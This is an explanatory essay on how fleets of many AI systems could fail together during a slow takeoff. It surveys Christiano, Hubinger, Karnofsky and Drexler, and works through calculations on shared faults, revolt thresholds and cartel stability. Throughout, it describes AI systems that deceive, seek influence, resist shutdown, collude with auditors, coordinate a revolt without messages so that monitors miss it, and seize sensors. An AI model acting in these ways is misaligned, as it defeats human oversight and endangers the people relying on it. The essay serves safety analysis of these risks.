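# Risks from many AI systems acting together during a slow takeoff

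## What a fleet of AI systems is, and what a slow takeoff changes

A fleet of AI systems is many AI systems running at the same time, either copies of one model or different models from rival companies. If AI improves over years rather than days, thousands or millions of capable systems will be at work before any one of them could overpower humanity alone. A failure that threatened human control during those years would therefore probably have to involve many systems. Much of the thinking in AI safety nevertheless developed around the failure of a single system, which is the easier case to start with.

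### From one faulty system to thousands

Suppose a firm hands its bookkeeping to an AI system that is misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. The firm wants accurate accounts, but training has produced a system that aims for accounts that pass inspection, so it hides its mistakes. Normally, an accountant compares the books with the bank statements and notices a gap, and the firm switches the system off. The developer then retrains it, or the firm buys another, while staff and other software keep the business going.

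If the same fault is in the bookkeeping systems of ten thousand firms, it may be easier to notice at first, because it has more chances to show. But many checks work by comparing records, and they find nothing if the bank's and the auditor's systems make the same mistake. Stopping the systems remains technically simple where one developer runs them all in its own data centres, although ten thousand firms then lose their bookkeeping at once. Retraining benefits from scale, because one repaired model can serve every customer. Scale probably hinders replacement most, because the substitutes must be free of the fault and available in large numbers. The number of faulty systems therefore hinders correction less than the lack of unaffected systems to check them against or replace them with.

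The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects people to rely more and more on AI systems to check other AI systems. *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023) describes a world in which AI systems write most code, make most trades and run warehouses and factories. When one of them misbehaves, other AI systems do most of the detecting and correcting, because humans understand too little of what is going on and often act too slowly to do it themselves. Christiano did not consider this bad in itself, since good AI also keeps bad AI in check in the hopeful versions of the future, but it does make human safety depend on the systems not all failing at once. He saw the danger as a future one, and guessed that people would probably have been fine if every deep-learning system of early 2023 had turned on them together. Those systems were much weaker than the ones now in use.

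### Models, instances and the size of present fleets

A model is a large file of numbers, produced by training, that determines how an AI system responds to its inputs. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own task and memory. A developer trains a model once and can then run as many instances as its chips allow. All of these instances share any flaw in the model, while a one-off mistake by one instance affects only that instance's work.

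Switching off an instance ends one job and leaves the model unchanged, whereas retraining the model changes every instance that starts from the new version. An instance can also go wrong even if its model is sound, because of something it read or an instruction someone gave it. In that case, retraining may not fix the problem.

Large fleets already exist. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published measurements of how much of its research and development AI was doing. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform for research and engineering. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps, for instance by writing and running code.) Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gave the number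 as over 30,000. Both figures cover only part of one company's activity, so the world's total must be much larger.

Anthropic also described how it monitors this fleet, which it does mostly with automated systems. Mint reported that an online monitor checks every action before it takes effect. In August the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 in total. A separate system checks the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most pressing cases go to people. In this respect, at least one company already resembles the world Christiano described. The figures don't measure how many harmful actions the monitors miss, or any blind spots that monitors and agents share.

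The capacity to run such fleets is growing quickly. A November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put annual growth in agentic inference capacity at 4.6 times, compared with 2.6 times for computing capacity overall. Agentic inference capacity is roughly the amount of agent work that the world's AI chips can support. At that rate, agentic inference capacity would grow about 450 times in four years. The number of agents would grow less than that if models get larger, because larger models use more capacity per agent.

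### Slow and fast takeoff

Takeoff is the transition from AI having a small influence on the world to AI having an overwhelming one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* classifies takeoffs by how long they take: a fast one takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, lists these definitions alongside a test proposed by Christiano, under which a takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, which is closer to the present rate, doubling takes more than two decades.

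In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) expects a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the real thing, so somebody will build it first. He adds that a slightly worse version of extremely powerful AI would itself transform the economy and military power, so the strongest systems would arrive in a world already full of weaker but valuable ones. Opponents can accept that weaker versions come first but argue that the stronger ones could follow almost immediately. The first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942, also had a slightly worse predecessor, a pile not quite able to sustain a chain reaction, but it existed only about an hour earlier. The dispute is therefore about how useful the weaker systems are, and for how long, before the stronger ones appear. Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra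 Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

In the usual picture of a fast takeoff, one system pulls so far ahead that all others are too weak to help or hinder it, and the outcome depends on whether that system is aligned. A slow takeoff spreads capability across many systems, none of which determines the outcome alone. People get warnings and practice correcting problems, and they can use weaker AI systems to oversee stronger ones. But they also come to rely on systems they may later need to switch off, and one laboratory's success at alignment does not ensure that the others release aligned systems.

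*"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that people should drop the word "slow" because readers will take it to mean that powerful AI is far off. A takeoff that passes Christiano's test for slowness can also be abrupt. *a slow takeoff might still look fast* works through a simple case in which AI can substitute perfectly for human labour and its output triples every year. With human output set at 100 and AI output rising from 1 to 4, 11, 33 and then 100, total output goes from 101 to 200 in four years, and ordinary human growth carries it past a full doubling. The next year AI output reaches 300 and the total doubles again, to 400. This takeoff counts as slow, even though AI added only two or three per cent to the economy in the first of those years. Some critics object to using output as the measure at all, because AI systems could put events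 beyond human control before growth picks up.

Companies could also be running fleets of AI systems in a takeoff that counts as fast under Christiano's test. World output is growing far too slowly to double in four years, so if overwhelmingly powerful AI arrived within a year or two, the takeoff would probably count as fast, however many agents were running by then.

### Where progress stands

The most detailed recent evidence on the pace of AI development comes from inside Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible and attributed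 roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, also with much uncertainty. Outsiders can check little of this, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a reply included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster too.

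Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI, but a doubled pace of progress would not necessarily keep accelerating. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model such feedback loops by multiplying elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. As a hypothetical example, if a 1% gain in capability leads to a further gain of 0.5%, the next round adds 0.25% and the effect dies away. If it leads to a further gain of more than 1%, the acceleration sustains itself. The paper's rough calculation finds that the loops are currently too weak to sustain acceleration, though they appear to be strengthening.

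This does not guarantee a slow takeoff. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that extreme "intelligence explosion" scenarios may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

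### Three kinds of joint failure

The systems in a fleet can fail together without any contact between them. If a carmaker fits the same defective brake part to every car of one model, hundreds of them may crash on the first icy morning, in towns far apart, without influencing one another. The brake defect is a shared fault, meaning a defect that many systems have for the same reason. Ten thousand instances of a coding model would have a shared fault if they all left out the same security check.

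Coordination means that systems adjust their actions to one another, either by exchanging messages or because each expects the others to do the same. Two petrol stations on one road can keep their prices high without their owners ever speaking, because each expects the other to keep its prices high too. People often want systems to coordinate. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic demonstration from April 2026 in which nine agents worked in parallel on an AI safety problem and shared their findings through a common forum. They recovered 97% of a performance gap, of which two human researchers had recovered 23% in a week. Coordination becomes collusion when the people responsible for the systems did not want it.

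An interaction failure is harm that comes from how systems affect one another, even though each works properly when tested alone. For example, a microphone held too close to a loudspeaker causes a howl, though neither device is defective. Similarly, one AI agent might delete files that look unused while another restores files that look missing. Each would be doing its job correctly, but together they would repeat the cycle all night and run up costs.

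These differences affect testing and repair. A thorough test of one instance can expose a shared fault, because every instance has it. The same test can miss collusion, which may appear only when a partner is present, and it cannot find an interaction failure. Retraining a model may fix a shared fault, but fixing the problem between the two file-handling agents more likely means changing the rules about who may touch which files. Real cases will also combine these kinds of problem. For example, each copy of a model can reasonably predict that the others will behave as it does, so their similarities may make it easier to coordinate without messages.

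### Three views and four questions

Writers on AI fleets disagree about how the number of systems affects risk. One view is that similar systems fail together. Developers use similar methods and data, so a fault in one system is likely to be present in many, including those that monitor others. Christiano's account of simultaneous failure is an example of this view. A second view is that many systems keep one another in check. Systems with different tasks, owners and aims have little reason to side with each other against people, and any system that plots risks being exposed by others. A third view is that systems that are safe alone can be unsafe together, so even a fleet of well-behaved systems needs to be tested as a whole.

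Four questions divide these views, and evidence can bear on each of them:

- Do separate systems join forces when nobody has told them to? Mutual checking works only if they mostly do not.
- How far do different systems share faults, and can they pass faults on? If models from rival developers go wrong in the same places, variety offers less protection than it seems to.
- Does a group do more, or worse, than its members would alone? If it does not, testing systems one at a time is nearly enough.
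- Can people still correct a fleet once it has gone wrong? The answer depends on whether enough sound systems remain to do the noticing and the replacing, and on whether the faulty ones accept being stopped.

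## The view that similar systems fail together

People who hold this view think a large fleet of AI systems is dangerous mainly because of what the systems have in common. In 2019, Paul Christiano gave the best-known account of how similar systems could fail together. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, added reasons to expect the systems to be alike. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that AI systems of merely human ability could win because there would be so many of them.

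### How society loses the ability to recover

In Christiano's 2019 account, developers train AI systems by trying out an enormous number of ways of behaving and keeping the ones that score well. A system that pursues the developers' goal will score well, but so will one that pursues influence for itself, because good results lead people to give it more work and trust. Developers therefore can't tell from the scores alone which kind of system they have trained.

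Christiano didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Influence-seeking could be common, because influence helps with many goals and only a few of those are what the developers intended. But training changes a system in small steps, and it may settle on roughly the right behaviour while the system is still too simple to benefit from scheming. He found this only partly reassuring, because in a more sophisticated system, a little more influence-seeking could raise its training score as much as a slightly better grasp of the task. He thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

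A company that gives more responsibility to AI systems that seem honest may worsen the problem it is trying to solve, because seeming honest becomes the best way to gain responsibility. Inspection works as long as the inspectors understand more than the systems they inspect. Once AI systems can outthink people, the inspectors have to be AI systems too, produced by the same kind of training.

At first, influence-seeking systems mostly behave well, because being useful is how they gain influence. A few still fail. Christiano imagined an automated company that takes the money and runs, and a law-enforcement system that starts seizing resources and resists when officials try to shut it down. People deal with each case as it comes. But a society that catches every small failure early may never experience a medium-sized one, which might have persuaded it to take expensive precautions.

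Meanwhile, people depend on AI for more and more. Eventually society could not recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many of the automated systems it relies on fail together. This changes the incentives of every influence-seeking system, even if the systems themselves don't change. Before this point, a system that turned on its users could expect people to switch it off, so it did better by continuing to work. Afterward, if enough other systems fail at the same time, nobody can switch it off, and it may gain more by holding power after the collapse than by continuing to cooperate.

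Christiano expected the collapse to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because people would first become unable to recover when they were already struggling. A few systems would fail under the unusual conditions, which would make conditions more unusual and cause more systems to fail, while frightened people also made mistakes. He also described a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it.

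This account combines breakdown with revolt. Some systems fail in a crisis because training never prepared them for it, an ordinary shared fault that requires no hidden goals. Others stop cooperating on purpose because the crisis gives them an opening. Confusion from the breakdown can help the revolt succeed. People can repair and rebuild after a breakdown, but after a revolt they face powerful systems that they probably can't get rid of. Christiano saw this as the main difference between a revolt and a normal accident.

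One reader who went back to the account for concrete examples found it too vague and became less confident in it. It leaves open whether the failing systems must include armies or power grids, and how closely the systems would have to cooperate to stop people from dealing with them one at a time. These gaps are serious because without such details nobody can tell how close a society is to the point where it can no longer recover.

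### Illustration 1: a thousand systems, each with a 1% risk

A simple calculation shows why shared faults matter so much. If each of 1,000 AI systems has a 1% chance of turning bad within a year, and the risks are independent, about 10 will turn bad. The chance of 50 or more turning bad is less than one in a billion billion, so there will almost always be at least 950 sound systems to notice the bad ones and take over their work.

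Now suppose that all 1,000 systems are exposed to the same possible fault, so there is a 1% chance that every system turns bad and otherwise none does. The average number of bad systems is still 10. In a third case, the fleet consists of ten models with 100 copies each, and each model has its own 1% chance of a fault that affects all its copies.

| | Average number that turn bad | Chance of at least one | Chance of 50 or more | Chance of all 1,000 |
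|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent faults | 10 | 99.996% | below 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰ |
| Ten models, 100 copies each | 10 | 9.6% | 9.6% | 10⁻²⁰ |
| One fault shared by all | 10 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Having ten models instead of one makes a moderate failure more likely, because any of the ten can go wrong, but it practically rules out losing the whole fleet. This protection disappears quickly if the models have even a little in common. If nine-tenths of each system's risk is specific to that system and one-tenth comes from a fault they all share, there is still about one chance in a thousand that all 1,000 systems turn bad together.

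The table also shows that a clean record is very weak evidence of low risk when systems share a fault. If faults were independent, a year without a single bad system would be strong evidence that the true risk is far below 1%. But with one shared fault, 99 years out of 100 are clean even when the risk is 1%.

### Why the systems might be alike

Hubinger argued in 2020 that AI systems in a takeoff will probably be much alike, especially in how well aligned they are. His reasons are mostly economic. Training an advanced model costs far more than running it, so its developer will run many copies and adapt them to new tasks instead of training a new model for each. Most other organisations will find it cheaper to buy access than to build a rival. Some, such as a government that doesn't want to depend on a foreign model, will build their own anyway. But because a failed training run is so expensive,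 they will probably copy the method that has already worked.

He expected the systems to stay similar, because developers would use their first advanced systems to help build the next ones, and the new systems would tend to inherit the alignment or misalignment of the old. He thought smaller and more reckless groups would eventually be able to build something equivalent to the first advanced system, but that the leading systems would by then be so far ahead that these groups would pose little threat to humanity's survival.

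If Hubinger is right, aligned and misaligned systems will rarely exist side by side, so people can't count on aligned systems to defeat misaligned ones. Almost everything then depends on whether the first advanced system is aligned. Hubinger pointed out that this danger, usually associated with a fast takeoff, could arise just as well in a slow one with many competing organisations, provided that they all use roughly the same AI.

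Historical examples support both sides. One reader noted that the main fighter planes of the Second World War, such as the Spitfire, the Messerschmitt 109 and the Japanese Zero, were very similar even though they came from rival countries. Another pointed to the Manhattan Project, which developed two atomic bomb designs because nobody was sure which would work better, and both worked. The conclusion depends largely on what one compares, since fighter planes resemble one another far more than vehicles in general do.

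The main objection to Hubinger concerns fine-tuning, which means training a general model further on narrower data for a particular job. A critic agreed that the underlying algorithms would be alike, but expected the fine-tuning data to differ greatly between tasks and thought that alignment depends heavily on such data. He noted that people were already fine-tuning GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, for many purposes. On this view, a sales assistant and a medical assistant built on the same model could have quite different faults, or only one of them might be faulty.

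Hubinger replied that fine-tuning matters only up to a point. He thought that once a model is general enough to do all the tasks, fine-tuning mostly tells it which task to do. In his view, the model is either really trying to do what people ask or doing the tasks to serve some other aim, and changing the task doesn't change its motive. The critic asked what would have to change between GPT-3 and the systems Hubinger had in mind. Hubinger answered roughly that the model would have to pursue an aim of its own fairly consistently, though he said he was quite uncertain about this.

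They also disagreed about whether misaligned systems would have the same wrong goals. Hubinger expected training to go wrong systematically, by producing simpler substitutes for the intended goal, so two separate training runs would tend to produce similar substitutes. Another participant expected the wrong goals to be more or less random, in which case misaligned systems from different developers would have much less in common.

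The critic did expect most systems to end up about equally well aligned, but because he thought people would work to make all of them safe. He also thought developers would learn from early faults, so later systems would differ from earlier ones. Others doubted that rivals would copy the safety work along with the rest, since a company in a hurry might skip whatever it doesn't need for everyday performance. Hubinger thought copying the safety work too would be the easiest and least risky option.

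The dispute is therefore about where misalignment comes from. Specialised systems may all have the same fault if it comes from general training, but different faults if it comes from fine-tuning. Measuring how similar models are in practice can help settle this.

### Illustration 2: when joining a revolt pays

A shared inclination to revolt would do no harm as long as each system expected to lose. In his 2023 talk, Christiano argued that even when all the systems together could take over, it is reasonable for one of them to try "if and only if" the others try too. He compared this situation to a human revolt or coup, with two stable outcomes. Either every system stays in line because it expects the others to crush a rebel, or every system rebels because it expects the others to rebel.

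Suppose that a system gains G if it joins a revolt that succeeds and loses L if it joins one that fails, while staying out brings neither gain nor loss. If p is the probability of success, joining is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average. This is more than zero only if

p > L / (G + L).

If a system loses four times as much from failure as it gains from success (L = 4, G = 1), it joins only when it estimates the chance of success at above 80%.

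In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 identical systems, each expects the others to act as it does. Because they are identical, they share the same threshold, and all will revolt once a joint revolt's chance of success passes 80%. The chance starts at 60% and rises by one percentage point a month as human control gradually weakens. All 1,000 systems behave perfectly for 20 months and revolt in the twenty-first, though nothing has changed suddenly in the world or in the systems. In a more varied fleet, some systems would have revolted at 50% or 65%, giving people a warning.

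Early movers can also set off a cascade. In Christiano's description, a few systems decide that a takeover will probably succeed and start acting strangely. This makes it look more likely that people are losing control, so more systems join, and some may deliberately tell others that it is time to act. An outside shock, such as a war, can start the same process by making it harder for people to notice and respond. If a joint takeover would be easier, fewer systems need to act before the rest join.

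Copies of one model can coordinate more easily because they can predict one another. Suppose a system will join a revolt only if it puts the chance of success at 80% or more, and the revolt has a 90% chance of success if enough systems join. A system among unfamiliar models might put the chance that enough of them join at 85%. Its overall estimate is then 0.85 × 0.90, or about 77%, so it stays out. A system that knows the others are copies of itself, with the same information, can infer that they will decide as it does. It can then put the chance of success at 90%, and it joins. The copies don't need to exchange messages, so monitoring their communications would not reveal the coordination.

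This would be harder for real instances because they have different tasks and see different things. One may have good reason to think it is time to revolt while another has none. The formula also assumes that a system gains nothing by staying out of a successful revolt. If it would get half the benefit anyway, joining adds only 0.5, and the threshold rises from 80% to 4 / 4.5, or 89%. Each system would then be tempted to let the others take the risk, a problem cartels also have.

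### Why AI systems would side with each other

The calculation assumes that AI systems would gain from a joint revolt, but they could just as well fight one another. Christiano faced this question about a story he published in 2021, in which people judge AI systems by their results because they no longer understand how the systems achieve them. Early on, an investment adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report excellent figures that don't match any real revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city, and they corrupt the city's communications so that everything seems fine.

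People respond sensibly each time, adding more cameras, audits of the auditors and penalties for claims that later turn out to be false. But this trains the systems to make sure no trouble is ever reported. Eventually the systems take over the sensors, keep the reports excellent, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

When a reader asked why the AI systems in this story all seemed to be on the same team, Christiano replied that they weren't. He imagined them competing constantly, as when the marketing systems of two burger chains fight over customers. But many of the systems would benefit from an outcome in which people are deceived and every report is good, whatever else they disagreed about, so they would tend to bring it about. He had no strong view on whether this would take explicit coordination.

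Another reader asked why an inspecting AI would not expose the plan to collect a large reward. Christiano conceded that it would if people could understand the warning, because they would train some systems to explain risks. His story requires plans so complicated that people can't see the harm even after someone points out every catch. His answer therefore depends more on people being unable to understand warnings than on AI systems being loyal to one another. He considered such complicated plans one of the more pessimistic parts of the story, which as a whole assumed a harder alignment problem and a worse outcome than he expected.

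The 2019 account describes systems that seek influence for themselves. A critic argued that the most influential of these systems have the most to lose from a catastrophe and will therefore police one another. He compared them to world leaders. The world might not recover if every leader launched a coup on the same day, but he thought this unlikely because the leaders have no way to coordinate and commit to it.

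The reply was that such things can happen without much agreement. In China's warlord era in the early twentieth century, many military commanders became independent rulers at around the same time. On this account, today's leaders refrain from coups mostly because they can't see what they would gain. The critic concluded that the answer depends on how powerful the individual systems are. A coalition strong enough to cause a catastrophe and benefit from it seems difficult to form if each system is about as powerful as a company, but fairly easy if each is about as powerful as a country.

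Similarity does not guarantee cooperation either. Humans are very similar and still fail to cooperate. Even two identical copies can conflict if each wants something for itself, such as more money in its own client's account. Hubinger accepted that AI systems may have preferences of this kind, at least if they faithfully serve different people, but he expected them to be much more alike than humans are. Similarity helps systems predict one another, but arguments from similarity do little to settle whether they would agree on how to divide the gains.

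### Winning by numbers

This would matter much less if AI systems acting together could not overpower people. Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* leaves aside why AI systems might attack humanity and addresses only whether they would win. He argues that they would not need to be cleverer than people, because there could be so many of them.

His calculation uses 2022 estimates and supposes that the first human-level AI arrives around 2036, that training it takes 10³⁰ operations (single steps of arithmetic), and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. The computing power that trained the system could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each, equal to about 6% of the world's roughly 5 billion people of working age. The copies could then earn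 money to rent more computers and run more copies.

The estimate of 300 million copies would fall to 30 million if each copy took ten times as much computing power to run. Karnofsky took his figures from a forecasting report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and adjusted them to fit an early arrival of human-level AI. According to Cold Takes, the report's central estimates would have given a larger number. Anthropic's main internal platform has about 30,000 agents, one ten-thousandth of 300 million.

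Karnofsky thought that if people tried to switch off the computers, this would make things harder for the AI systems but probably not stop them. The systems could persuade, pay or threaten people into renting property and servers for them, or stay on a company's own servers while appearing to do their normal work. Rival companies and countries might each have their own AI, but this would not help if the systems on all sides cooperated against people.

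A critic of the argument doubted that anyone could put so many copies to use so quickly. A manager who suddenly received a million new staff would need job descriptions, a hierarchy and some way to keep them from interfering with each other. New products also need factories, trials and regulatory approval, which take time however many researchers there are. He also noted that 10³⁰ operations would cost about 10 trillion dollars at 2021 prices, or around a tenth of annual world output. He still found a takeover plausible and didn't think it required such huge numbers.

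The larger limitation is that having many copies helps whichever side they are on. Three hundred million aligned systems would be a strong defence, and if half stayed loyal, the two halves might roughly cancel out. The number of copies therefore adds to the danger only if they are likely to unite against people.

### Whether people would get a warning

If systems fail together, people may not find out until it is too late. Hubinger expected no warning shot for deception, meaning a case where a system already in use causes obvious harm while trying to avoid detection. Deceptive systems that got through training could wait for the best moment and then act together. Another participant compared them to a ship's crew planning a mutiny. Discontent may grow for months, but the captain sees no small, failed mutinies because the sailors keep quiet until they are strong enough to win.

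The critic who had raised fine-tuning thought warnings would come in many forms. A system might be too clumsy to hide what it is doing, a researcher might expose it, or it might try a desperate plan because its developer is about to replace it. Similarity between systems would mainly remove the chance that one AI exposes another. Hubinger added that similarity would make desperate plans less likely too, since a system loses less if its replacement shares its goals.

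The critic assumed that capabilities would grow without sudden jumps and that the problem would still be unsolved when AI systems became able to cause each level of damage. He then estimated a 60% chance of a failure that does a lot of damage and makes headlines everywhere, but only a 20% chance of a failed attempt to take over the world. So he too thought that the clearest warning, a failed takeover, would probably never come. He expected lesser deceptions to alert people instead, just as people learn about human dishonesty without seeing anyone try to conquer the world.

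Christiano thought the kind of failure depends on what the systems are trying to get. A system satisfied with controlling its own computer for thirty seconds would produce harmless, visible failures, which are excellent evidence. If developers respond by training their systems not to repeat each failure they catch, the systems may learn to behave well, or they may learn the more dangerous lesson that "if we're going to do something bad, it's got to be bigger". He didn't know which they would learn. He put the probability of the outcomes he described at tens of percent, well short of very likely. He expected that if the problem is real, experiments will probably show it clearly in advance.

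## The view that many systems keep one another in check

A group of AI systems might give trustworthy results even if nobody can make any one of them trustworthy. A company doesn't need a perfectly honest bookkeeper if its auditor, its bank and the tax office each have their own reasons to report a false entry. Supporters of this view expect similar checks to work in AI fleets, even if some of the systems are misaligned.

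### Why collusion might be fragile

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, made the most detailed case for this view in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He considered AI systems that answer questions far better than any human expert could. Such systems could help solve safety problems, but many researchers had dismissed the idea. They argued that any one system might deceive its users, and that if people used several to check each other, the systems would collude. Drexler replied that collusion succeeds only under certain conditions, most of which the systems' developers control. He listed five, and added communication as a sixth in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a revised version with comments from 2025.

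| | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | few need to take part | many need to take part |
| Effect of a defector | it works even if some refuse | it fails unless all take part |
| Similarity | they share histories and aims | their histories differ and their aims conflict |
| Communication | any system can contact any other | information flows only through a few channels |
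| Decisions | they decide repeatedly and see each other's actions | each decides once and most actions are hidden |
| Knowledge | all of them know that these conditions hold | they know little about their situation |

Suppose a government asks several AI systems for a plan to protect its power grid, and one of them proposes a plan with a hidden weakness that AI systems could exploit later. Other systems, trained to find flaws, examine the plan. The weakness stays hidden only if every critic stays silent. The proposer can't contact the critics and doesn't know which systems they are, and it won't remember the case afterwards, so it can't reward their silence. If each of ten critics independently has an even chance of reporting the weakness, the chance that all ten stay silent is about one in a thousand.

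Drexler thought developers would want most of these arrangements anyway, because competing proposals improve answers, varied critics catch more errors, and a fixed model that starts each task without memories gives steadier results. His revised version describes how an organisation might divide the work. Some systems compete to draft plans, people choose among the plans with advice from competing critics, specialised agents carry out small steps, and other systems report to people on budgets and progress.

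One supporter of the argument added that a system without memory can't tell whether a question comes from a real user or from a test. If it deceives people whenever deception looks useful, it will also do so in tests, where training can correct the behavior.

### Whether clever systems would cooperate anyway

The standard objection is that a human arrangement will not stop twenty systems much cleverer than people from making a deal that benefits all twenty. Each could work out how the others are likely to reason and cooperate with those it expects to cooperate in return. Giving them conflicting aims may not prevent this. Two systems that each aim to control everything would still both prefer tossing a coin for control to having people switch them both off. Only systems with exactly opposite aims would have nothing to gain from a deal, and the critic who raised this objection doubted that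 present training methods could set aims so precisely.

Drexler had anticipated a version of this objection. He argued that even if nearly isolated systems could infer that others like them exist, they would also infer that there are critics, judges and competitors unlike them, and would conclude that joint deception is too risky. He also wanted his opponents to state their assumptions. He thought that dismissing such a promising approach required something close to a theorem, rather than general remarks about clever entities. The critic agreed that a formal proof was unlikely, because some possible set of twenty systems would certainly betray one another, but he doubted that anyone could find such a set with current methods before it was too late.

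Others questioned whether misaligned systems would side with each other over people. If the systems' aims are more or less random, people are just another possible ally. Several partly aligned systems might also correct each other's errors. If two systems both want to keep people alive, but one wants to remove their pleasures and the other wants to increase them, they could compromise by leaving people as they are. The critic answered that AI systems could predict one another well enough to rely on a bargain, but people couldn't predict the systems well enough to join it. Copies of one model may well be able to predict one another this well, but it is less clear that unrelated systems could.

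More practical objections concerned the conditions themselves. Copies of a model may collude with each other, systems that work over the internet are hard to keep apart, and language models learn from much the same text. Drexler replied that these examples show only that some arrangements fail, which doesn't contradict his claim that some succeed. He would count several copies as a single source of information. People could also deny the copies a shared clock so they can't coordinate their timing, or rerun them from a saved state in different circumstances to see whether their behaviour changes. In another comment, Drexler pointed out that defectors make large conspiracies harder even among humans, and that designers can deliberately make AI systems different.

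This argument is a good defence of the original proposal, which concerns a set of systems that somebody designs to resist collusion. It is weaker when applied to a fleet that develops across an economy without anyone choosing the whole arrangement. Businesses want agents that remember earlier work and exchange messages, as Anthropic's nine research agents did, and these features make collusion easier. If Hubinger is right about similarity, the agents will often run the same model too. The evidence from present systems is mixed. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that most models show some tendency to collude when they have a secret channel, but that agents that plan to collude often don't carry out the plan.

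### Illustration 3: when a cartel holds together

Cartels show why a group can fail to cooperate even when cooperation would benefit every member. Suppose n sellers agree to keep prices high and share a total profit of 1 in each round of trading. Each seller earns 1/n per round while the agreement holds. If one seller undercuts the others, it takes the whole profit for one round, but the agreement then collapses and nobody earns anything afterwards.

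The discount factor δ measures how much a seller cares about the future. It is the value today of one unit of profit in the next round, so a seller with δ = 0.9 values next round's profit at nine-tenths of today's. Keeping to the agreement for good is worth

(1/n)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = 1 / (n(1 − δ)).

Cheating is worth 1. Collusion therefore holds only if 1 / (n(1 − δ)) is at least 1, which means

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

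| Sellers | Share of each | Smallest discount factor | Longest time cheating can go unnoticed, at 5% interest a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.5 | 14 years |
| 10 | 10% | 0.9 | 2.2 years |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.999 | 7.5 days |

Larger cartels need more patient members, because each member's share is smaller while the reward for cheating stays the same. The discount factor δ can also stand for the chance that the sellers will meet again. If that chance is constant, they meet 1/(1 − δ) times on average, so a cartel of 1,000 holds only if its members expect to deal with one another at least 1,000 times. Drexler's systems without memory decide once and never meet again, so their δ is 0 and even a cartel of two collapses.

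The last column is less reassuring, because a round lasts until the other sellers notice the cheating and respond, so quick detection makes even a very large cartel stable. At an interest rate of 5% a year, 1,000 sellers can keep prices high as long as they discover cheating within about a week. AI agents trading on a shared platform might discover it within seconds. Having many agents would then do little to prevent collusion, unless they could cheat in secret or expected to stop working together soon.

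Real cartels need more than patience. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists other conditions, namely a small group that meets repeatedly, large gains for all, barriers to newcomers, ways to detect and punish cheating, and weak outside supervision. The formula doesn't account for newcomers, for example, though a new seller outside the agreement could undercut everyone in it.

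The formula also assumes that each seller wants the profit for itself. Suppose instead that each values a unit of another seller's profit at w units of its own. The condition becomes

δ ≥ (1 − w)(1 − 1/n).

If w is 0.5, a cartel of 1,000 needs a discount factor of only 0.4995, slightly less than two selfish sellers need. If w is 1, as it is for instances that share an aim, the required discount factor is zero, and collusion holds even if the members never meet again. None of them gains by taking everything for itself, so none has a reason to cheat, and the others don't need to detect or punish cheating. Copies that each want more money for their own client would be much closer to an ordinary cartel.

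A plot to seize control also differs from a cartel because most of the gain comes at the end, so a plotter can't cheat as a cartel member can, by lowering its price. The closest it can come is telling people about the plot, which benefits it only if they reward it for informing.

### What carries over from laws against cartels

Competition authorities already reward informers. Under leniency programmes, the first company to confess to a cartel escapes punishment while the others face heavy fines, so each member has a reason to confess before the others do. When the European Commission fined a group of truck makers 2.93 billion euros in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. Other members received smaller reductions, depending on when and how much they cooperated.

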